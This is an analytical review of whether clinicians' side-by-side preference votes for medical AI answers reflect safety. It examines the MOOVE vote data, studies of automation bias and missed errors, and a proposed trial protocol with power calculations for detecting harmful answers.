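CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations by 241 clinicians to train and assess its own medical model. If clinicians' votes don't reflect some kinds of harm, training a model on those votes will do little to teach it to avoid those harms.

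Elhassan and colleagues compare each vote with the scores the same clinician gave the two answers. For harmlessness, the chosen answer scored lower than the other in 4.0% of votes (the Safety Contradiction Rate) and the same or lower in 46.0% (the Safety Non-Informativeness Rate). The two answers therefore scored the same in 42.0% of votes, and the chosen answer scored higher in 54.0%. The table gives the same breakdown for the other criteria.

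| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored higher | Chosen answer scored higher, equal scores excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 97% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 96% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 93% |

These rates come from 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the total, and the paper doesn't show whether the rest were similar.

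When clinicians gave the answers different scores for harmlessness, they chose the one they considered safer 93% of the time, so their votes rarely contradicted their own views of safety. Often, though, a vote contained no information about safety because the clinician saw no difference in safety between the answers. Elhassan and colleagues treat both kinds of vote as evidence that preference and safety diverge, but only a contradiction means that a clinician chose an answer despite thinking it less safe.

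The paper doesn't show how many of the equal scores came from two safe answers and how many from two dangerous ones.

Votes on answers with equal harmlessness scores can also put the less safe model first. Suppose clinicians compare models P and Q on 100 questions. They score the two answers as equally harmless on 42 questions, Q's as safer on 33, and P's as safer on 25. If they choose the safer answer 93% of the time when the scores differ, P wins about 26 of those 58 comparisons. If P also wins 70% of the 42 ties because it writes more clearly, it gains about 29 more wins and comes first with about 55 out of 100.

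### How far to trust the scores

The 93% figure may overstate how closely votes are tied to safety, because the same clinician voted and gave the scores. A clinician who has decided that B is the better answer may score it higher on every criterion, including safety. Votes and safety scores would then rarely conflict, even if safety had played little part in the decision.

A better test would compare one clinician's vote with another clinician's safety scores. Elhassan and colleagues don't report this, but *MeditronFO*, from the same laboratory, shows how much clinicians on the platform disagree. Of the 1,325 pairs reviewed by two or more clinicians, 576 (43%) received the same overall verdict from every reviewer. Kappa between two clinicians' overall verdicts on the same pair was only 0.22.

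Agreement on safety was also low, even when clinicians agreed on which answer was better overall. Among the 576 pairs with a unanimous overall verdict, kappa for which answer was safer was 0.31, the lowest of five criteria, compared with 0.51 for clinical soundness and 0.62 for how well an answer fitted the setting.

Elhassan and colleagues measured agreement on the scores themselves and found that harmlessness scores were moderately reliable and accuracy scores less so. The two analyses therefore give different impressions of how much clinicians agree about safety. Either way, a second clinician's safety score would probably match the vote in fewer than 93% of cases.

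### Surface features and safety

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to measure what the votes depend on. They fitted three statistical models to predict votes. The first used differences in the accuracy and harmlessness scores. The second used what they call surface signals, which are length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness. The third used refusals and what they call escalation, such as telling the reader to seek urgent help.

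They measured each model's success with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to all the votes, and $\ell_0$ is the same quantity for a coin toss. A value of 0 means that the model predicts no better than a coin, and a value of 1 means that it predicts every vote with certainty. Since a coin gives each vote a probability of one half, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the clinician's actual choice is

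$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1-R^2}$$

| Features used | $R^2$ | Typical probability of the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

The surface features did slightly better than the safety scores. Elhassan and colleagues report shares of 51.6% and 48.3%, and suggest that fluent writing misleads doctors. The surface share was larger in every specialty they list, from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology.

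The safety scores and the surface features overlap heavily in what they explain, since their separate $R^2$ values add up to about 1.14, more than the maximum. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises $R^2$ by 0.180, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.143. Either group could explain the other 0.408, which is more than half of the total. This division is rough because pseudo-$R^2$ values don't add up exactly, but it suggests that clinicians mostly voted for answers that they scored higher on everything. The paper also reports that answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness scored lower on all the other criteria, which fits this pattern.

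Calling completeness a surface feature is also odd. The velotrine answer that leaves out the clotting test is incomplete, and the omission could injure the patient. A doctor who rejects it for that reason is responding to medical content, but this analysis may attribute the vote to surface features. The researchers would have to report length and layout separately from completeness to show how much presentation matters. They show that preferred answers were longer than rejected ones, but not how well length alone predicts the votes.

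Refusal and escalation each occurred in no more than about 8% of answers in any group the paper reports. Because both features were usually absent from both answers, they can't explain many votes, however strongly doctors feel about them when they appear. The result for these features therefore doesn't show that doctors are indifferent to caution.

### Are the preferred models less safe?

Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models. Their table lists each model's Bradley–Terry preference score and the percentage of its harmlessness scores that they count as failures (−1 or lower).

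| Model, from most to least preferred | Preference score | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% |
| Qwen VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.3 Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% |
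| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

According to the paper's conclusion, the most preferred model (GPT-OSS) had a failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for "a more conservative model". The only model in the table with a rate of 7.2% is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in clinicians' preferences. GPT-OSS should win only about 52% of comparisons between the two. DeepSeek, which ranked third, had the lowest failure rate. For safety, the second or third model would have been a good choice, unlike the first.

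A figure in the paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. At face value, this would mean that preferred models fail less often, the opposite of the paper's argument. It would support the argument only if the researchers had used rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model. But the numbers in the table give a correlation of −0.06, not 0.61 with either sign, whether one uses the values themselves (Pearson) or their ranks (Spearman). For accuracy failures, the correlation with preference score is −0.17.

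A correlation near zero fits the claim that a preference ranking gives little information about safety, but it is weak evidence because there are only twelve models. The 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, so preferred models could be considerably safer than the others or considerably less safe.

The models were also given different cases, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians gave some models images to interpret, including recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), and the accuracy failure rate on ECG cases was 87%. GPT-4o got some of these cases, but the text-only models got none. This affects preference scores less, because both models in a pair answer the same case. One model could win most of its comparisons on very hard cases and still have a high failure rate, while another could lose most of its comparisons on easy cases and rarely fail.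 Preference and failure would then look unrelated even if clinicians always chose the safer answer.

Some of the failure rates are also hard to reconcile. When the researchers divided the cases by length, harmlessness failure rates were 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones. No model in the table has a rate above 18%, and a combined rate can't exceed the highest rate that goes into it, so the two analyses must have used different data or counted failures differently. The cases were often designed to provoke errors, so none of these percentages estimates how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

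Votes may track accuracy less well when answers are long. Among short answers, the more preferred models tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.62), but there was no relation among long answers (0.01), possibly because errors are easier to miss in them. However, long answers may also have come from harder cases, and correlations across a dozen models are unreliable.

### Correcting votes with safety scores

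As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician chose answer A but rated answer B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count the vote as a win for B. They then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Several AI models changed rank, but the researchers warn against treating the new order as definitive because the models faced different cases.

Clinicians' votes contradicted their harmlessness scores in 4.0% of cases and their accuracy scores in 2.1%, so the rule would reverse at most about 6% of the votes behind those rates. The 42% of votes with equal harmlessness scores would change only if the accuracy scores contradicted them.

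The rule can also make the ranking less safe. Suppose a clinician gives answer A +2 for harmlessness and +1 for accuracy, gives answer B −1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy, and sensibly chooses A. Because B has the higher accuracy score, the rule as the paper states it reverses the vote, and the more harmful answer wins. Reversing votes only on harmlessness would avoid this, but it would still reverse the vote of a clinician who chose an answer scoring +1 for harmlessness over one scoring +2 because they judged that a large gain in usefulness was worth a small loss of safety.

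Its most serious weakness is that it can't correct for errors that clinicians miss. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, A gave 6 harmful answers and B gave 2, but A won between 57 and 60 of the comparisons because its answers were clearer. Suppose the doctors had also scored the answers, and the scores differed only when a doctor noticed a harmful error. A doctor who noticed an error would have scored that answer lower and voted for the other, so the vote and the scores would agree. A doctor who missed the error would have given both answers the same score. There would be no votes to reverse in either case, so the adjustment would leave the ranking unchanged, with A still first despite giving more harmful answers.

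The same thing happens with velotrine if the clinician recognises the doubled dose but doesn't know about the interaction with warfarin. The clinician scores the answer with the right dose higher for harmlessness and votes for it, so the adjustment doesn't change the vote. Only a clinician who knew about the interaction, or had a list of what a correct answer must contain, would score both answers as harmful.

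## What clinicians notice and decide when they use one answer

A clinician who doesn't notice an error can't vote against it or, on a platform like MOOVE, score it as harmful. To measure how often clinicians miss errors, researchers have to know in advance which advice is wrong, so they can plant mistakes or use questions with an established answer. In most such experiments, clinicians see one piece of AI advice and then make a decision, as they usually do at work.

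### Wrong advice on purpose

The clearest figures come from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious they looked, and saw a suggested category for each. They believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

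| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even with the images in front of them, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

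The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion, so part of the drop could be due to harder images. A simulated study of 223 health professionals included that baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved alone. Correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more to advice that is hard to check. A surgeon who asks about velotrine is a non-specialist and would have to find the drug's label to check the dose.

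Explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors. In a side-by-side study, the answer with the fuller explanation would probably get more votes for the same reason.

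### A wrong answer with a convincing citation

Unlike these experiments, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrieval system that shows its sources. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system running on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right, and could then change their own.

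The researchers didn't plant any errors, but they knew the right answer to every question. Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. The table covers the cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
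| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when CORA's answer was wrong and its citations didn't seem to support it. But they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation did seem to support CORA's wrong answer.

Trusting the citations still helped physicians on average, gaining them 93 right answers and losing them 15. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who checked a question thought a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Preferring answers with apparently supportive sources is therefore reasonable, but it gives doctors little protection when a source is misleading.

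These figures depend on only 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician was right. The researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random. A question with a passage that seems to support the wrong answer may be harder, and physicians may have been less sure of their own answer from the start. The physicians also had to inspect every source, which few doctors do at work, so ordinary users might react differently.

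### Why the more accurate answer may not help more

The effect of AI advice on decisions depends on four things. Let $m$ be the share of questions on which the doctor is wrong and the AI right, and $n$ the share on which the doctor is right and the AI wrong. Let $r$ be the rate at which doctors adopt the AI's answer in the first situation, and $s$ the rate at which they keep their own in the second. Accuracy then changes by

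$$mr-n(1-s)$$

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, $m$ was 23.2%, $n$ was 6.5%, and $r$ and $s$ were both about 64%. These values give an expected gain of 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 points, because physicians also switched to a wrong answer six times when CORA had apparently agreed with their correct one.

So an AI system helps most when it is right about things that doctors get wrong. Suppose that doctors know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and that systems P and Q each answer 88 correctly. P gets all 70 of those right and 18 of the other 30, while Q gets 60 of the 70 and 28 of the 30. At the adoption rates from the CORA study, P would add about 12 correct decisions and Q about 14 or 15.

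Doctors comparing the two systems' answers might well prefer P, because Q makes ten mistakes on questions they can judge, while most of its advantage is on questions where they can't tell which answer is right. Their vote could then favour the system that helps less. This is only an illustration, and a panel of specialists would judge the answers better than these doctors, but a fair vote about accuracy could fail to predict decisions in this way.

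By the same counts, physicians would have been right in about 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%) if they had always followed CORA, compared with the 82.6% they achieved with its help. They made more errors by ignoring correct advice (61 decisions) than by accepting wrong advice (17).

Chanda and colleagues can't say how much retrieval contributed to the physicians' gain, because no physician saw an answer from the same model without retrieval. They did test the models without physicians. On questions where the search system classified its evidence as sufficient, retrieval added 1.4 points for Llama 4 on exam-style questions and 10.9 on case reports published after its training. For GPT-5, the gains were 0.3 and 3.4 points. Fewer than half of the questions met that standard, so these figures leave out the cases where retrieval was most likely to fail.

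### Advice that is missing

All of these errors were wrong statements, or wrong answers among several options. Omissions may be the more common danger, and they leave the reader no statement to check.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the NOHARM test from 100 written consultations in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. For each case, they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a wrong recommendation. An error is severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors by AI systems.

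That share depends partly on how the test works. An automatic grader compared each answer with the list and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. Such omissions can still be harmful; for example, the clotting test that one velotrine answer left out is a follow-up action.

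Doctors correct drafts well when they know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. A doctor correcting a note was usually in the room with the patient and can check the text against what they remember, which isn't possible when looking up an unfamiliar drug.

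*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented statement and six omissions. The invented statement described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the statement. To judge how serious the omissions were, the researchers checked notes that the same physicians had written by hand for those cases, and found the same item missing in 21 of 36. They concluded that the omitted details were probably not critical to safety.

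Only 15 of those 36 handwritten notes (42%) contained the item missing from the AI draft, so a reader who compared the draft with one of them would have had a chance to notice the omission less than half the time. The items were minor and came from only six cases. A more important item would appear in a second text more often, but two answers from the same model are likely to share more omissions than an AI draft and a physician's note.

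### An experiment that is still missing

Nobody seems to have shown clinicians answers with the same planted errors both alone and beside a second answer. Such a study would directly test whether comparison helps them detect harm. Without it, the opposing claims that a second answer exposes omissions and that a polished second answer distracts from errors are both only plausible predictions.

Much of the material needed to test what comparison adds already exists. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that randomly gave physicians AI recommendations with or without errors. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning. In the design listed by Syfrah, physicians assess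 six written cases with AI recommendations, half of which contain deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some of the physicians also see colour-coded signals of how much confidence each recommendation deserves. If another group saw a second AI answer instead of the coloured signals, the trial would measure what comparison adds.

The second answer would have to be correct in some cases and repeat the error in others, because the doctor has no disagreement to investigate when both answers make the same error.

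The NOHARM study provides a little evidence on this from AI reviewers. Models revised answers to the consultations, and they scored 2.6 points higher on average when revising a different model's answer than when revising their own. The researchers suggest that different systems make partly different errors, which a reviewer can catch. If the same is true of doctors, comparing two different products would expose more errors than comparing one model with and without retrieval. But the reviewing models had to write a better answer, while judges in a comparison only have to pick one.

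### Trials with and without AI

Randomised trials can show whether an AI tool improves decisions, at least on test cases. The best-known early trials used GPT-4, which is now far behind current models. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with ordinary resources. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 could have helped moderately or done slight harm.

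The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five cases that required decisions about treatment and further tests. The cases came from real patients, and physicians received the information in stages. Scores were 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 (interval 2.7 to 10.2), and each case took about two minutes longer. GPT-4 may help more with treatment than with diagnosis, but the trials also used different cases and scoring.

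Both trials compared AI with no AI, so they can't show which of two AI answers helps more. They also show that a good answer doesn't automatically lead to a good decision. In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 performed strongly alone, but having access to it didn't clearly help doctors. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, gave physicians an AI opinion either first or as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary resources, but neither did clearly better than the AI alone.

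For a trial with a more recent model, the NOHARM researchers recruited 101 generalist physicians, each of whom wrote management plans for six of the consultations. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including commercial AI tools. The researchers scored all 606 plans with the same list of actions and automatic grader they had used for the AI systems.

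Physicians wrote modestly better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored below the leading models alone. The NOHARM researchers read the conversations and found that GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out of the plan. Plans combining the physicians' own recommendations with all of GPT-5.4's would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the GPT-5.4 answers they had received.

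In the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence led by 31 points on completeness. If doctors leave out much of what an AI suggests, a more complete answer may win the comparison but have much less effect on the patient's treatment. Some of the omissions may have been sensible, or the result of writing short plans under test conditions, but the grader would have penalised the physicians either way.

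### What the trials can't show

Most of these trials used written case descriptions, a point that *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes about earlier research. That study tested spoken AI suggestions given while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, and it also reports a sign of overreliance. In all such studies, physicians know that someone will score their work. This may make them more careful than usual, although, as in side-by-side studies, no patient is at risk.

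*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a different result from a trial in real care. The trial tested whether using a chatbot called PreA changed what physicians wrote in their clinical notes. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing notes from consultations with and without PreA, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper presents this as strong evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's content. But a test of overall patterns in notes could easily miss a few wrong doses, and the same result would be expected if the chatbot had no effect on decisions.

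Serious errors are too rare for trials of this size to measure how often doctors catch them. In the NOHARM trial, physicians wrote 202 plans in each condition. The clinical search tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of benchmark cases, so at that rate physicians using such a tool for 202 plans would have met about 6 to 11 severe errors. That is too few to tell whether doctors catch half of them or three quarters. Researchers can plant more errors, but physicians who see many mistakes may become suspicious and check more than they would at work.

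### PRECISE

PRECISE (NCT07037940), run by Montefiore Medical Center in New York, is the trial that comes closest to comparing retrieval with a general model. It compares how well physicians work with OpenEvidence and with GPT-4. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, a copy of the registry entry, internal medicine residents and senior physicians each attend one 90-minute video session. They are randomly assigned one of the two tools and use it to solve cases based on real patients. The questions cover diagnosis and treatment decisions. PlainTrial lists the main outcome as a score from 0 to 100%, assigned by six trained raters who don't know which tool the physician used.

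The researchers originally planned for 56 participants, and the trial ended on 30 December 2025. In April 2026, the trial's record listed 27 enrolled participants, according to AI Analytics. In August it listed 41, according to Tundra Space, but had no results.

A trial with 41 physicians can detect only a large difference between the tools. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If scores vary as much as they did in the treatment trial by Goh and colleagues, which had 92 physicians and an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, the smallest difference that PRECISE could reliably detect is about

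$$2.8\times\frac{10.2-2.7}{2\times1.96}\times\sqrt{\frac{92}{41}}\approx 8\text{ points}$$

The same calculation with the diagnostic trial gives about 9.5 points. Both figures are larger than the benefit of access to GPT-4 in those trials. Two AI tools are likely to differ by less than that, so PRECISE may well show no significant difference even if one is better.

Like other comparisons of whole products, PRECISE can't isolate the effect of retrieval, and doctors now have far better general models to choose from. Its design is still suited to testing whether side-by-side preferences predict better decisions, because it randomly assigns tools and scores what physicians decide. If the researchers had also asked a panel to compare the two tools' answers to the same cases, they could have checked whether the preferred answers led to better scores.

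### Did the preferred tools lead to better decisions?

No study described here measured both which AI answers clinicians preferred side by side and whether those answers led to better decisions. The large comparisons collected clinicians' votes but not their decisions. Goh and colleagues scored decisions in their trials but tested only one AI tool, so clinicians had no second tool's answers to compare.

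The condition in the NOHARM trial that let physicians use any resource comes nearest to testing whether the tools they prefer lead to better decisions. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians had chosen its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. The company has an interest in that finding, and popularity isn't evidence of better decisions. In a post hoc comparison of plans by the tools physicians had used, only some tools were associated with better plans. Physicians could use several tools for the same case, and those who chose a particular tool may also have been better doctors or had easier cases. A trial that assigned the tools at random would avoid this problem.

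*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reports that internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at almost the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Adopting advice doesn't always lead to the right decision, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions showed. Because ratings and adoption were both nearly equal across sources, the comparison also can't show whether doctors act more often on advice they rate higher.

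Researchers can also compare preferences with the quality of the advice, judged by what would happen if a doctor followed it exactly. The clinical search tools scored higher than the general models on the NOHARM test, even after a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models' scores. This ranking agrees with the preferences of the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues, who preferred OpenEvidence, but not with those of the NYU physicians, who scored general models higher. Two studies can't establish how often physicians' preferences match the quality of the advice, particularly since the versions of the systems differed. The trial also showed that doctors don't follow advice exactly.

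Tundra Space lists another study that should bring the evidence closer to practice. It will examine whether OpenEvidence leads to appropriate decisions when residents in family medicine, internal medicine and psychiatry use it during their clinical work. If the researchers also asked the residents to compare its answers with another tool's, they could check whether the residents preferred the answers that led to better decisions.

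## How to build a comparison that can detect harm

A side-by-side study can measure harm if clinicians also judge each answer separately and someone else looks for the errors they miss. MOOVE collects votes and safety scores for the same answers, and Feng and colleagues worked out most of the randomising and blinding. The following protocol combines these methods to compare one model with and without retrieval, and adds an independent check of the medical content.

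### Preparing the questions and answers

Researchers should draw the questions at random from those that clinicians have asked at work, so that the harm rates reflect ordinary use. They can add questions about doses and drug interactions to find more errors, but they should report those results separately.

The same model answers each question twice, once with retrieved passages and once without, using identical instructions and settings so that nothing else differs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Feng and colleagues set it to zero for the general models, which makes two answers less likely to differ by chance. The researchers also save the retrieved passages so that they can trace an error to the search or to the model.

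Each question goes to a clinician in the relevant specialty, who is more likely than other doctors to recognise an error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this matching may make judgements of clinical usefulness worse. A smaller group of general physicians could therefore vote on the same pairs to show whether likely users prefer the same answers as the specialists.

The software shows both answers in the same format and in random order, and hides citations at first. The researchers don't shorten the longer answer, because retrieval may affect length, but they record both lengths for the analysis.

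### Judging harm before choosing

The clinician reads one answer at a time and fills in a harm form for each before seeing the two together. This makes the clinician less likely to pick a favourite and then rate it as safer. For the velotrine answers, the forms might look like this.

| Question on the form | Baseline answer | Retrieval-augmented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could acting on this answer injure the patient? | Yes | Yes |
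| Which sentence is at fault, or what is missing? | "200 mg twice a day" | No clotting test for a patient on warfarin |
| How severe would the injury be? | Serious | Serious |
| How likely is it? | Likely | Possible |

A single harm score can't distinguish a mild rash that is almost certain from a fatal bleed that is very unlikely. The lowest score on MOOVE has a similar problem, because it covers both dangerous and materially misleading answers. If a reviewer identifies the sentence at fault, other reviewers can check it. An omission has no such sentence, so the form also includes a question about what is missing.

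Before collecting any data, the researchers decide which ratings will count as harmful, for example a rating that serious injury is at least possible. Otherwise they could pick a threshold afterwards that favours one system.

The clinician sees both answers on the screen and chooses A, B, "tie" or "neither is safe". Analysts can use Davidson's model for the ties, but they should count "neither is safe" separately. The software then reveals the citations and lets the clinician revise the ratings and the choice. Finally, the clinician guesses which answer used retrieval, to test the blinding.

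Clinicians need some practice with the form. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical study in which seven evaluators have two hours of training, rate ten practice outputs and discuss their disagreements before the evaluation starts.

### Finding the errors clinicians miss

A pharmacist or other trained checker who hasn't seen the clinicians' ratings checks every dose, warning and contraindication against drug labels and current guidelines. The checker also opens the cited sources to see whether they support the text. To catch omissions, the checker lists what a safe answer must contain before reading either answer.

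If only the clinician or only the checker marks an answer as harmful, a second clinician in the same specialty decides. The second clinician doesn't know who raised the concern or which system wrote the answer. The researchers keep the original ratings to measure how often a clinician reading alone misses a harmful error.

### How many pairs a study needs

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The corresponding values from the normal curve are 0.84 and 1.96. To distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, a study needs

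$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx194$$

pairs with a winner. If a quarter of pairs end in "tie" or "neither is safe", that means about 260 pairs in total.

Harm takes far more. Suppose the baseline gives harmful answers to 4% of questions and the retrieval version to 2%. If the two systems answered different questions, each would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.04\times0.96+0.02\times0.98)}{(0.04-0.02)^2}\approx1{,}140$$

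answers. When both systems answer the same questions, shared errors cancel out of the difference. If $u$ and $v$ are now the shares of pairs in which only the baseline answer or only the retrieval answer is harmful, the number of pairs needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[u+v-(u-v)^2\right]}{(u-v)^2}$$

The difference $u-v$ is 2 points in every row of the next table, but the number of pairs falls as the two systems share more of their errors.

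| Both answers harmful | Only baseline harmful ($u$) | Only retrieval harmful ($v$) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (errors unrelated) | 3.92% | 1.92% | about 1,140 |
| 1% | 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | about 380 |

Two answers from the same model probably share many errors, so comparing them in pairs should make a difference in harm easier to detect. But nobody knows the overlap in advance, and a pilot of 100 pairs would contain only one or two shared errors, too few to estimate it. A cautious team would plan for 1,140 pairs. Partway through, it could count the pairs with exactly one harmful answer, without learning which system produced it, and revise the target number of pairs.

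A small study can easily find no harmful answers even when the system produces some. If 1% of a system's answers are harmful, the chance of seeing none in 300 is $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$, so zero harms in 300 answers is compatible with a true rate near 1%. The same applies to individual specialties. Elhassan and colleagues report no harmlessness failures among 41 answers in general surgery, but a true rate of 7% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

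A study of patient information about a vaginal infection, *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, put 61 questions to five chatbots and detected no overall difference in safety. All five produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content. The confidence intervals were wide, so the result is weak evidence that the chatbots were equally safe.

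### Repeated judges and repeated questions

These calculations treat every pair as independent. If 100 clinicians each judge eight pairs and $\rho$, the similarity among one clinician's votes, is 0.05, the 800 votes carry as much information as about 590 independent ones, which is still more than enough for the win rate. A strict clinician also marks more answers as harmful, but the checker and the second clinician reduce the effect on the final count.

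If three clinicians judge each pair of answers, any harm in an answer should still count only once, because all three are judging the same two answers. Extra judges make the verdict on those answers more reliable, but they don't show how the system handles other questions. When the budget is fixed, adding questions usually improves the estimate of harm more than adding judges per question.

Feng and colleagues allowed for repeated questions with a bootstrap. They resampled whole questions at random, keeping all the votes on each question together, and recalculated the win difference each time. The spread of the results gave the confidence interval. A mixed model can adjust for clinicians and questions at once. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that clinician $j$ prefers the retrieval answer to question $i$, leaving out ties and pairs where neither answer is safe,

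$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\mu+c_j+q_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical preference for retrieval, $c_j$ is the clinician's own leaning, and $q_i$ is the effect of the question.

### A sample result

Suppose a study of 800 pairs, each judged by one clinician, produced these results. The rows are based on the final harm decisions, so they include errors that the voting clinician missed.

| Final harm decision | Baseline preferred | Retrieval preferred | Tie | Neither is safe | Total |
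|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer harmful | 331 | 254 | 175 | 0 | 760 |
| Only baseline harmful | 6 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Only retrieval harmful | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Both harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 344 | 272 | 178 | 6 | 800 |

The published summary would then report votes and harm separately. For simplicity, the intervals here ignore repeated judges.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
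|---|---|---|
| Win difference for retrieval | −9.0 points | −15.0 to −3.0 |
| Harm rate, baseline | 4.0% (32 of 800) | 2.8% to 5.6% |
| Harm rate, retrieval | 2.0% (16 of 800) | 1.2% to 3.2% |
| Pairs where both answers were harmful | 1.0% (8 of 800) | 0.5% to 2.0% |
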